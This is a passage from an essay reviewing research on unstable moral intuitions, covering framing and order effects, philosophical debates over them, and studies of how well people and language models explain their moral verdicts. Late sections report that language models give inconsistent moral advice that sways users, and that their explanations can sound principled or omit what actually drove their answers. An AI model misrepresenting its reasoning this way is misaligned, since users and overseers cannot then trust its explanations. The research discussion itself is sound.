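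The new study did not replicate the effect on the doctrine of double effect. In it, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the conditions differed slightly from those in 2012, and too few participants had taken the closest equivalent of the original test to settle the matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that philosophers' views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face depended on whether they had read Push or Drop. So there is fairly strong evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases, but only weak evidence that it changes their principles.

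### Learning, memory and other explanations

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argued that many supposed order effects could result from learning. Someone who reads Push before Switch may notice a feature of Switch that she would otherwise have missed, and it is not irrational for her to answer differently because of it. They would reserve "order effect" for differences that remain when people answer only after seeing every case. They also pointed out that the order of evidence can matter, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from the reverse, and that people don't stop trusting perception because it shows order effects too.

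Eric Schwitzgebel replied that experts on the trolley problem are unlikely to learn anything from reading it once more, and that the worry about moral judgement comes from the size of the effects, not their mere existence. He also noted that participants gave their views on the doctrine of double effect after seeing all the cases, so a difference there would count as an order effect even by his critics' definition. This point is now much weaker, because the 2015 study did not find that difference. His answer about experts is better, but it assumes that they have little left to learn, and philosophers still publish new arguments about these cases.

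Regina Rini raised a different puzzle about the 2012 results. Philosophers who already knew the trolley cases should have remembered their earlier verdicts, which the order of two questions cannot change. Peter Singer, for example, if asked whether we may ignore distant poverty but not a drowning child, would remember the answer he has defended for decades rather than work one out. Rini suggested that the philosophers whose answers shifted had either never formed a view or knew that their intuitions varied. If so, they might not be the ones who build theories on those intuitions.

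The 2015 study was partly an answer to this. It asked people whether their opinions had been stable and found that those who said yes were just as open to influence. Rini objected that few professionals like to describe their opinions as unstable, so simply asking them may not identify the philosophers who have settled intuitions and use them in their work. Her objection seems fair. Nobody has tested the dozen or so people who have written most about trolleys, and Schwitzgebel himself expects that their judgements would be stable.

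These experiments also provide little evidence about how long an effect lasts. Philosophers rarely read two such cases in a row without any surrounding argument, and the order in which they read them on a website will not settle their views permanently. Schwitzgebel suggests that if a minor influence can shift a verdict one way today, another may shift it the other way next month. The experiments are consistent with that suggestion but did not test it, because each person answered on only one occasion.

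### The size of framing effects

The 2015 study also included a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease puzzle with 800 lives at risk, and a matching story about a nuclear accident that threatened 600. Among philosophers, 79 per cent preferred the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32 per cent did when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent. These figures are for the first disaster each person read about, so learning from an earlier case cannot explain the gap.

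One defence is that the two descriptions differ slightly in meaning. David Mandel has suggested that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have produced the same gap when people met the opposite wording in their second story, but preferences there moved closer to an even split. They add that philosophers familiar with the puzzle know the numbers are meant to be exact, yet familiarity did not shrink the effect. This makes Mandel's explanation unlikely for these participants, although it could hold for others.

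The gap of 47 percentage points is between two groups of philosophers, and each philosopher saw only one wording, chosen at random. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong objected in 2021 that comparisons between groups cannot alone establish how often a single person's judgement depends on the framing. Such a comparison can still set limits. Because the two groups should be alike, at least 47 in every 100 philosophers would have answered differently under the other wording. The number could be as high as 89 if many people shifted in the unexpected direction and cancelled out some of the usual shifts. Finding the true number would take repeated tests of the same people under both wordings.

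The disease puzzle is famous because its effect is so large, which makes it a poor guide to the usual size of framing effects. McDonald and colleagues pooled published experiments in which researchers described the same moral choice by either its good or its bad outcomes. The average effect, *d*, was 0.50. (This *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread within a group, and is unrelated to the conflict rate *d*.) Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22.

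Suppose we pick one person at random from each group and see which of them leans further in the direction one wording favours. If the wording had no effect, the person who read it would lean further half the time. With an effect of 0.50, that rises to about 64 per cent of the time, and with 0.22, to about 56 per cent. By a standard conversion, the effect of the disease puzzle on philosophers was about 1.1, or five times the corrected average. Correcting for missing studies involves a good deal of guesswork, so the figure of 0.22 is uncertain too, but the typical change of wording clearly moves moral answers far less than the best-known example does.

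### Language models

A language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. Language models are also convenient to experiment on, because a researcher can start every conversation afresh, with no memory of the last answer. Their consistency has some practical importance, since many people now ask them for advice. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which inconsistent advice from ChatGPT on trolley-style dilemmas shifted users' own judgements by more than the users realised.

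An August 2026 study found contradictions in up to 78 per cent of comparisons between AI models' responses to moral prompts. The researchers wrote four moral scenarios, such as whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the language of duties, consequences and virtues, and gave them all to three models. They translated the responses into formal logic with help from another AI system and human annotators, then looked for conflicts between responses to prompts of the same kind.

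The 78 per cent figure is the worst result in the study, and it comes from only nine pairs of responses, seven of which conflicted. These were responses to prompts about duty in the scenario of the mother with dementia. Over the whole experiment, the published results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent. Many combinations of model and scenario produced no conflicts.

Even the lower figure may not measure framing effects as defined here. One prompt about the mother asks whether it is right to lie to her in breach of a universal duty of truthfulness. Another asks whether it is right to tell her the truth and so put a rigid rule before the duty to protect her. These prompts ask about opposite acts and emphasise different duties, so they differ in more than wording. The standard for a conflict was also loose. Nokhiz and colleagues work through an example in which neither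 response reaches a firm verdict. The responses count as conflicting because, according to one, the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and according to the other, it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Two people could give these answers without disagreeing.

The study also lacks a baseline. The researchers did not give a model the same prompt several times, so some of the conflicts might have appeared even if the wording had stayed the same. The three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) are small, and the newest is from 2025, so we can infer little from the results about the larger systems that most people use.

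In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested the effect of wording more cleanly by rephrasing moral dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" changed places. They found that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no", whichever act it stood for, so the models' advice could change with the phrasing of the question. The human participants did not show this bias.

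## Do unstable answers make moral reasoning useless?

People often change their answers to hard moral questions within a week, and the order of two questions can sway even philosophers. This instability proves that some verdicts are wrong, but it doesn't support the conclusion some philosophers draw, that nobody should trust a moral verdict just because it seems right. Someone who wavers can still be right far more often than chance, and wavering is easier to correct than a steady mistake.

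### From framing effects to unjustified intuitions

Sinnott-Armstrong argued for the pessimistic conclusion in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), well before he and Rehren ran their week-to-week test. He counts effects of both wording and order as framing effects. His argument has four premises.

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified without confirmation from other beliefs.
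2. If moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So their moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without confirmation from other beliefs.

On this view, even if the kidney judge finds it obvious that A should have the kidney, her belief is justified only if she can infer it from something else she believes, such as a principle about waiting time together with the patients' records. The argument is against intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified even if the believer cannot infer them from anything else. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture slides on moral psychology, quotes Sinnott-Armstrong's boldest statement of his thesis, that "no moral intuitions are justified noninferentially".

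That thesis makes it hard to see where confirmation could begin. The judge's principle about waiting time is also a moral belief, and if it rests on an intuition, it needs confirmation too. Even premise 2 depends on the assumption that wording and order make no moral difference. Sinnott-Armstrong could fairly answer that hardly anyone doubts this assumption, however it is worded, but then at least one moral belief seems justified without further support.

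### How much framing is too much?

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) accepts premise 1 but argues against premises 2 and 3. Almost no source of belief is perfect, not even eyesight, so for moral intuitions to be unreliable, framing must change verdicts often enough to make error likely. Sinnott-Armstrong never set an exact limit, but he thought a belief was clearly unjustified if the believer should put its chance of being false as high as 45 per cent.

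To estimate how often framing matters, Demaree-Cotton compared the answers of groups who saw the same case framed differently. In one experiment, a man lies about a fault in the car he is selling. Among people who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88 per cent rated the lie as worse if told to a friend, compared with 66 per cent of those who read the friend version first. She concluded that the order determined the answer of 22 people in every 100, and that the other 78 would have answered the same way in either order. Across 30 statistically significant effects from published studies, the share who would have answered the same way averaged 80 per cent and fell below 70 per cent for only four of them.

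Each person saw only one order, so these percentages show only that between 22 and 46 people in every 100 would have changed their answer about Nick had they seen the other order. The results for the philosophers and the disease puzzle have a similar limit.

Stability is also not the same as being right. Andow (2016) pointed out in *Reliable but not home free?* that Demaree-Cotton had conflated the two. If framing changes 20 per cent of verdicts, reliability could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, as it could for the judge who reversed herself on 20 of the surgeon's 100 pairs.

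That still weakens Sinnott-Armstrong's argument. Framing would have to change 90 per cent of verdicts to prove an error rate of 45 per cent, and the largest effect in Demaree-Cotton's survey changed 40 per cent. She also suspects that most moral intuitions are more stable than the ones in her survey, because psychologists tend to test unusual dilemmas about which people have no strong view. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, for instance, insists that no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child just for the sake of doing so. The kidney experiments fit her suspicion, since people almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs.

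Outside the laboratory, several influences may act on a judgement at once. If each of three framings had an independent 20 per cent chance of changing a verdict, only about half of verdicts (0.8³) would stay the same under all three. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on such combinations. The influences are probably not independent, however, because someone with a firm view is likely to resist all three, while someone who is torn may be swayed by each.

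It also matters who is affected. An average of 20 per cent could mean that everyone's verdicts depend on framing a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people's verdicts always do. Demaree-Cotton expects something in between. Experiments that test each person once cannot distinguish these possibilities, though in the week-to-week tests of sacrificial dilemmas, more than half the participants reversed at least one verdict.

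Demaree-Cotton says that the judge has not inferred her intuition from other beliefs, even if she trusts it only after learning that framing effects are modest. This seems right. Someone who checks that her glasses are clean removes a reason to distrust what she sees through them, but she does not infer from clean glasses that there is a tree outside.

### Firm and faint intuitions

Andow grants, for the sake of argument, that people would mostly reach the same verdict under either framing, but objects that framing can still change how strongly they hold it. In his example, John and Jane both think it wrong to claim welfare benefits without a legal right to them, and both think the state should support people with certain disabilities. John is sure of the first and lukewarm about the second, while Jane is the other way round. They agree on both points but will probably design very different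 benefits systems.

A brief effect on the strength of a moral judgement could have lasting consequences. A student whose class on climate change always comes straight after one on reproductive ethics might find the claims of future generations slightly more or less compelling that term, and this might influence which essays she writes and eventually which career she chooses.

Andow's best evidence comes from an experiment in which people judged several trolley cases in one of two orders. On a six-point scale, the average rating for opening a trapdoor under a man to stop the trolley was 3.24 in one order and 2.12 in the other. Both averages are on the same side of the midpoint, as one would expect if people opposed the act in either order but more firmly in the second. But the share who opposed it also rose, from 52 to 80 per cent, so much of the shift may have come from people who changed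 sides. The experiment does not separate changes in people's verdict from changes in how strongly they held it. It was also small, with 25 people in each group.

The worry is still reasonable, but Andow's remedy discards useful information. He suggests that philosophers stop giving weight to the strength of their intuitions and rely only on which way they point. But someone who thinks it wrong to let a child drown and acceptable to ignore famine needs to know which verdict she is surer of in order to decide which to give up. Strength is also informative because confidence ratings are good predictors of which cases get stable answers. It would be better to check whether an intuition stays strong when the case is reworded. Andow himself doubts that philosophers could ignore strength entirely, because they may weigh it without noticing.

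Intuitionists can also point out that many of them never relied on verdicts about whole cases, only on beliefs about what counts for or against an act. Philosophers who disagree about pushing a man in front of a trolley might all agree that his death counts against it. In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) tested whether framing affects such beliefs by varying whether the person in a trolley case was "you" or a stranger called Abigail. He found no effect in his first two experiments, which had about 200 people each.

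Other results from those experiments should bother intuitionists more. In the first, about a quarter of participants did not agree that causing an innocent bystander's death counted against an act. In the second, every participant judged both a case of pushing and a case of diverting the trolley, and 20 per cent agreed that saving five lives counted in favour of the act in only one of the two cases. Particularists could defend such answers, but they would have to explain why pushing stops the saving of five lives from counting.

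### Must an irrelevant influence be a bad one?

In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019), Joshua May argues that sweeping attacks on moral belief face a dilemma. Critics need to find a factor that is morally irrelevant and also mainly determines people's moral beliefs. But clearly irrelevant factors, such as the order of two questions, tend to have little influence, while influential factors, such as whether someone meant to cause harm, tend to be relevant. May cites Demaree-Cotton's survey to support his claim that order does not affect the vast majority of moral beliefs, and he treats Tversky and Kahneman's disease puzzle as an outlier.

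In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) reject May's estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if he were right about its extent. The evidence on extent is mixed. Demaree-Cotton's percentages understate how many people framing affects, which supports McDonald and colleagues, but their own later analysis of moral framing experiments found only a modest average effect of wording.

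Their second claim is plausible whichever estimate is correct. If 20 of the judge's 100 verdicts depend on wording and she doesn't know which, she has some reason to doubt all of them. She can reduce that doubt by rewording the questions and seeing which answers change. Framing effects give her a reason to check her intuitions, especially before a serious decision, but not to abandon them all.

May and his critics both assume that a belief is badly formed if an irrelevant change would have reversed it. Demaree-Cotton relied on this assumption in an earlier paper but rejects it in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*. She imagines an experimenter who makes her angry about something unrelated and then asks her to judge someone's conduct. The anger makes the question feel important, so she thinks carefully and notices an injustice. In a cheerful mood she would have daydreamed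 and said that the conduct was fine. Her mood has nothing to do with whether the conduct was wrong, but her careful judgement still seems justified. So critics have to show how an irrelevant influence works, not just that it exists.

Her example changes what we should say about justification, but it does not reduce the number of errors. The angry verdict and the cheerful one cannot both be right, even if one of them came from excellent reasoning.

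### How many of the answers were wrong?

In the week-to-week study of sacrificial dilemmas, an average of 14 per cent of people reversed their verdict on a given dilemma. If each dilemma has one right answer, one of the two verdicts in each reversal was wrong, so at least 7 per cent of all verdicts were wrong. This minimum ranges from 4 per cent for the dilemma with the fewest reversals to 10 per cent for the one with the most. It would be no lower if the sacrifice were optional, because "should" and "should not" would then both be wrong, and each reversal would contain two errors.

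These figures give only a minimum for the amount of error, and disagreement between people can show much more error than wavering does. In one of the hard kidney choices, 53 per cent of answers favoured one patient and 47 per cent the other. If one patient had the stronger claim, at least 47 per cent of the answers were wrong, even though people stuck to their usual choice on the hard pairs about 87 per cent of the time. May, who is otherwise optimistic about moral knowledge, takes the challenge from disagreement much more seriously than the one from framing. Making individuals more consistent would not remove that challenge, because two people can each be perfectly stable and still disagree.

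### Asking again

The surgeon can improve on an unstable judge's answers by asking the same question again and following the majority, but this doesn't help with a stable judge who is wrong equally often. Suppose three judges each get 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and their repeated answers to a question vary independently.

| Judge | How often two answers conflict | Right with one answer | Right by majority of five |
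|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 70% chance of being right on every question | 42% | 70% | 84% |
| Has a 90% chance on six questions in ten and a 40% chance on the rest | 30% | 70% | 72% |
| Is always right on seven questions in ten and always wrong on the rest | 0% | 70% | 70% |

The first judge's errors are all random, although she looks the worst because she contradicts herself so often. The majority of her five answers is right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25 answers is right 98 per cent of the time. Asking the third judge more times doesn't help, because she repeats her mistakes exactly.

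The second judge is probably more realistic. On the harder questions, where each of her answers has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of five is right just 32 per cent of the time. Taking the majority favours whichever answer she tends to give, so it helps on most questions but makes her less accurate on those she tends to get wrong.

Real answers are rarely independent. The judge may remember what she said last time and repeat it, or be in the same gloomy mood all afternoon. If there were an even chance that her mood that day made all five of the first judge's answers the same, the majority would be right about 77 per cent of the time instead of 84. The surgeon can reduce this dependence by asking on different days, leaving out names and varying the wording. Asking five colleagues may be better than asking one person five times, though less so if they all trained under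 the same professor and picked up the same prejudices.

The split in someone's answers is also informative. In the kidney experiments, people wavered most between patients to whom they seemed to give nearly equal priority. If the judge picks A ten times out of twenty, the surgeon learns that the choice is close by her standards, and if her standards are sound, choosing the wrong patient is only a small mistake. If she picks A nineteen times, he can treat the other answer as a lapse. But people can also waver over cases that aren't close. Someone may waver over killing one person to save five because she cannot decide whether a very weighty objection applies, and one of her two answers could then be a terrible mistake.

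### Does reasoning only defend the verdict of the moment?

All this assumes that the judge's answers reflect something better than mood or habit. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral verdicts mostly come from quick feelings, and that people then look for reasons to support them. On Monday the judge might choose A and cite his long wait, then on Thursday choose B and cite the years B would gain. If she always finds her reasons after reaching her verdict, asking her to think harder will only make her better at defending it.

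Some of the evidence for this picture has weakened. The order in which philosophers saw cases once seemed to influence their verdicts, and they then seemed to choose a principle to fit those verdicts. A larger study did not replicate the clearest example of this. Experiments had also suggested that disgust from an unrelated source, such as a foul smell, makes people judge more harshly. May reports that when researchers pooled these experiments, the effect was tiny or perhaps nonexistent.

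May also argues that a quick verdict can itself be a piece of reasoning. Someone watching the start of a film sees a couple sitting miserably in separate rooms and realises, without consciously working it out, that they have quarrelled. In the same way, people's moral intuitions respond to how much harm an act does, whether it was intentional and whether the person acted or merely let something happen, all of which people can argue about. May's account makes quick verdicts look less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that conscious argument can change them.

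Other experiments suggest that reasoning can change moral judgements. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people either a strong or a weak argument for accepting a case of harmless incest. People who had to wait before answering were more tolerant after the strong argument than after the weak one, but the quality of the argument made no clear difference to those who answered at once. Zachary Horne and colleagues (2015) asked people who had strongly endorsed a principle about saving the most lives to consider a conflicting case, in which almost everyone rejects sacrificing one person to save more. The participants became less confident in the principle, and the change was still there hours later.

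Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) ran a larger test in university classes, assigning 1,332 students to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second. Campus restaurant receipts showed that the share of the first group's purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the other group's stayed at 52. An optional video or the teaching assistants who led the discussions may have caused some of the change. Still, if students had used reasoning only to defend what they already thought, the class should have made no difference.

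These results are compatible with the finding that few week-to-week reversals seemed to be reasoned, because people left to themselves may waver for no reason yet respond to a good argument. The effect has limits, since most students in the meat class did not come to agree with its conclusion. Haidt may well be right about much everyday moral talk, but a reason the judge finds only after reaching her verdict can still be a good one, and her colleagues can check it.

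### What an unstable judge is good for

How much instability matters depends on what the judge's answers are for. If the surgeon has to give the kidney to someone this afternoon, an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time is better than a coin toss. She might have answered differently yesterday, which is a reason to get a second opinion if there is time, but not to ignore her.

A philosopher who tests a theory against verdicts on cases can be more demanding. Suppose two theories seem equally likely and disagree about a case. If the judge's verdicts are right 70 per cent of the time, one verdict makes the odds only 7 to 3 in favour of the theory it supports. Five independent verdicts for the same theory would make the odds about 69 to 1. A philosopher therefore shouldn't reject a theory over a single wavering intuition, and does better to rely on cases where the verdict stays the same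 after rewording and a night's sleep. Pushing the man in front of the trolley is a better test case than diverting the trolley, because the order in which the cases are presented hardly affects people's view of it. Even perfectly stable and widely shared verdicts may be prejudices, though, and collecting more of the same verdicts won't reveal this.

Advice is riskier, because the person receiving it may not know how unstable the adviser's answers are. In early 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against. When they showed this advice to volunteers facing trolley dilemmas, it shifted the volunteers' judgements towards its conclusion, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The volunteers also underestimated its influence.

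That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of how consistent current systems are. Its findings about people may stay relevant longer. In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers found that people followed ChatGPT's advice whether or not it came with reasons. The 2025 *PNAS* study of language models found a different fault, a tendency to answer "no" whichever act "no" stood for. A user may never discover this tendency by repeating her question, but she would by reversing its wording. An adviser that is consistently wrong about a question will mislead everyone who asks it, including those whom an inconsistent adviser would have answered correctly. Both kinds of adviser would be more helpful if they said when a case is close and gave the strongest objection.

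A hospital writing a policy has the most freedom, because it can collect verdicts from many people, under several wordings, before it commits to a rule. The written rule then treats patients the same way on Monday as on Thursday. But if the judges shared a mistake, the rule repeats it for every patient it covers, so the hospital should publish its reasons and let people who had no part in writing the rule challenge them.

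## Can a reasoner report the rules it follows?

The simplest way to find out which rule the kidney judge follows is to ask her. If she says that she goes by waiting time, an observer might take her word for it without checking her forty past decisions. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg similarly studied how children's moral thinking develops from how they justified their verdicts, and he assumed that the principles they cited were the ones they had used. Later experiments suggest that people can state some of the principles behind their verdicts but not others.

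### Principles in verdicts and in explanations

Testing Kohlberg's assumption requires knowing what people's verdicts depend on before asking them for reasons. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) had 332 website visitors rate how permissible it was for someone to cause or allow harm in each of 30 stories. The stories formed 18 pairs, and the two stories in a pair differed in only one respect.

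Each pair tested one of three principles. Under the action principle, harm caused by acting is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act. Under the contact principle, harm is worse if it involves touching the victim. Under the intention principle, which is the doctrine of double effect, harm is worse as a means to a goal than as a side effect.

In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows the boxcar and saves five people. Frank pushes the man off instead, which adds physical contact. Jeff declines to pull a lever that would keep the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and also happens to drop a man in front of it there.

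People's ratings followed all three principles. The average difference in ratings was in the predicted direction for all 18 pairs of stories and statistically significant for 17. People then saw the two stories of a pair side by side, with a reminder of which they had rated more permissible, and tried to explain why. An explanation counted as sufficient if it cited a real difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, even if that difference was not the principle being tested. The share of the 526 explanations that were sufficient varied greatly by principle.

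| Share of explanations that | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| were sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| cited a principle that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| expressed uncertainty about how to explain them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| blamed a slip or assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

(An explanation could fall into more than one category.)

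Most people could not say why they had rated the intention pairs as they did. With the contact pairs, people could usually identify the principle, but some then rejected it. One wrote that they had been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man. The people who rejected the principle lacked principle coherence, because their verdicts followed a principle they did not endorse.

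Because people's answers waver, some of the differences they had to explain may have been accidental, and those who said they had made a mistake may have been right. Accidental differences would be most common where a principle had little real effect. But the average difference in ratings was about half a point on a seven-point scale for both the contact pairs and the intention pairs, and people explained the contact pairs nearly twice as often. Accidental differences are therefore unlikely to be why people explained one type of pair more often than the other.

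A *sufficient* explanation is harder to interpret. Someone who sees the stories about Evan and Frank side by side can notice, as a stranger could, that only Frank touches the man. She can then offer this as her reason whether or not it influenced her. Cushman and colleagues accept that their method is better at showing that people did not reason consciously from a principle than at showing that they did.

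### Moral dumbfounding

In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed people about Julie and Mark, a fictional brother and sister who decide to have sex while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to repeat it, and keep it a secret that brings them closer. When people condemned this, the interviewer argued back. If they mentioned birth defects, he could point to the contraception, and if they mentioned emotional harm, he could remind them that there was none.

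At the start, 20 per cent of people said that what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, saying something like "I just know it's wrong". Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". Haidt attributed it to a flash of revulsion caused by the story, in line with his view that verdicts mostly come from quick feelings.

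Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that most people had a good reason, because they did not believe the story. They asked 24 students how believable its claims were. The students readily accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but tended to doubt that no harm would follow. Someone who thinks that sibling incest nearly always damages a family does not drop that belief because a story says otherwise.

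The interview made this reason hard to give, because a person who keeps mentioning harm after the interviewer has insisted that nobody was harmed may seem slow or uncooperative. The interviewer's reply also does not answer people who object on other grounds, such as a duty not to sleep with relatives or the recklessness of the act. In a further experiment, Royzman and colleagues found that they could get people to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding while those people still had reasons that the counterarguments did not address. The participants later took back their admissions that they had no reasons. Under a stricter test that accounted for people's beliefs about harm and their moral standards, the estimated rate of dumbfounding was about zero.

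Haidt could answer that people doubt the happy ending *because* they already condemn the act. This is less likely because the 24 students did not have to give a moral verdict, though they may have condemned the siblings silently. He could also cite his report with Björklund, quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, that people were dumbfounded more often when a second task distracted them, although their verdicts stayed the same. But distraction would also make it harder for people to put their disbelief into words. The original interviews are therefore poor evidence that people had no reasons.

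Even a real case of dumbfounding would not show that people cannot report their rules. A person who condemns Julie and Mark may be following the rule "brothers and sisters must not have sex", which she can state even if she can't defend it to a hostile interviewer. Cushman and colleagues make this point, and their experiment is better evidence on self-knowledge because it did not require such a defence. The researchers asked people to justify their ratings, but an answer could count as sufficient just by giving a factual difference between the stories as the basis for them. Most explanations of the intention pairs were still insufficient.

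### Defending an answer one never gave

People can also fluently explain a verdict they never reached. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles, and others rated topical issues, such as whether the state should be forbidden to conduct large-scale monitoring of email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

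The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered part of its first page. When people turned that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to the board and came off, revealing the same statements with their meanings reversed. For example, "forbidden" became "permitted", while the person's rating stayed the same. The experimenters then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, including two to statements that had been reversed.

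People missed just over half of the reversals, even though the experimenters counted a reversal as noticed if the person said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of people missed at least one of their two reversals. For 53 per cent, three independent raters agreed that the person had argued at least once for the opposite of their original view.

Some of these people had clear opinions. The answers whose reversals they missed were on average 2.2 points from the midpoint of the scale, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at either end. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals. Politically active people noticed more often, but only when the statements were about topical issues.

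If someone opposes surveillance and then argues for it a few minutes later, her argument cannot be a report of what led her to oppose it. Yet her explanation is likely to sound like anyone else's, since the raters could estimate altered ratings from what people said at least as well as unaltered ones. A clear and confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that the reasons in it produced the answer.

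The experiment doesn't show that people's explanations are false when nobody has altered their answers. An issue like surveillance has serious considerations on both sides, and a person who knows them can argue for either. Participants also had good evidence that the altered answers were theirs, which appeared on their own questionnaires beside their own marks. Hall and colleagues add that the result is hard to reconcile with the view that moral verdicts come from gut feelings, because a reversed statement should then have felt wrong.

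### Reported and fitted weights

A reasoner can also report the right considerations but misjudge how much each one mattered. Keswani and colleagues looked for such errors among the 132 people who completed all five sessions of their kidney experiment. At the end, these people scored how much each of the patients' eight features had influenced them, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in their own words. The researchers compared these reports with the importance of each feature in a statistical model fitted to the person's choices.

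The scores differed most from the fitted weights among the people who gave the most stable answers. Their choices seemed to depend on very few features, but they reported that many had mattered. One could conclude that the steadiest judges know themselves least, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference between groups was on the border of statistical significance, and there was no clear difference in the rankings or the written descriptions. (That does not mean the rankings were accurate, only that no group's were clearly worse than another's.)

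The scoring scale may also have created part of the gap. People rated the strength of each feature as 0, 1, 2 or 3, in favour of a patient or against. Suppose the judge's choices depend almost entirely on the years of life a patient would gain, but the other seven features occasionally tip a close case. She might honestly report a 3 for years gained and a 1 for everything else. Years gained then gets 3 points out of 10, or 30 per cent of the reported influence, even if its fitted share is 80 per cent. She could come close to 80 per cent only by giving most of the other features a 0, as if they never mattered.

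The fitted weights can also be inaccurate. If the judge considers a patient's drinking only when everything else is equal, she may be right to report it, although a model fitted to a few hundred choices might give it almost no weight. If her report and the weights disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but finding out which requires further choices.

### Sophisticated justifications from language models

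Language models produce moral justifications very easily, so the same question arises about them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. They collected more than 600 responses by posing each dilemma in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher.

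Another language model then assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages. People in the lowest two stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those in the middle two appeal to social expectations and rules, and those in the top two appeal to abstract principles such as human rights. The scoring model put 86 per cent of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent for people in the figures the researchers used.

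For most models, the stage of the justification broadly matched the choice. The association between the two was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models tended to give top-stage justifications for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B showed the largest mismatch. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling, and suggest that the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning like them.

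This mismatch need not be a contradiction. The researchers sorted choices by whether they broke or followed a rule, and expected the highest stages to go with principled rule-breaking. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and someone can have a highly principled reason for obeying a rule. If a model tells a doctor to be honest because patients have a right to decide about their own lives, it has given a top-stage reason for following a rule. The choices also depended heavily on the dilemma. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley problem, and nearly all followed it in the doctor's case.

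The scoring has problems too. Three different scoring models gave similar average stages, but no human checked the scores, and all three models may give higher scores for the same vocabulary. The published figures also conflict. In one place, 10 per cent of all responses are at stage 4. In another, only two of the 13 models gave any stage 4 responses, in about 11 per cent of their answers, which would be under 2 per cent of the total.

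Kasat and colleagues concede that responses alone cannot show what process produced them or whether training caused the pattern. They also note that the language of Kohlberg's highest stages resembles what developers train models to produce, so a high score may be weak evidence of how a model reasons. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

A more direct test is to change something that ought not to matter and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. Kasat and colleagues cite Miles Turpin and others (2023), who found that models' step-by-step explanations could leave out what had driven their answers. This test is closer to what Cushman's group did with people, because the experimenter knows what influenced the answer before reading the explanation.

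### Testing what the judge says

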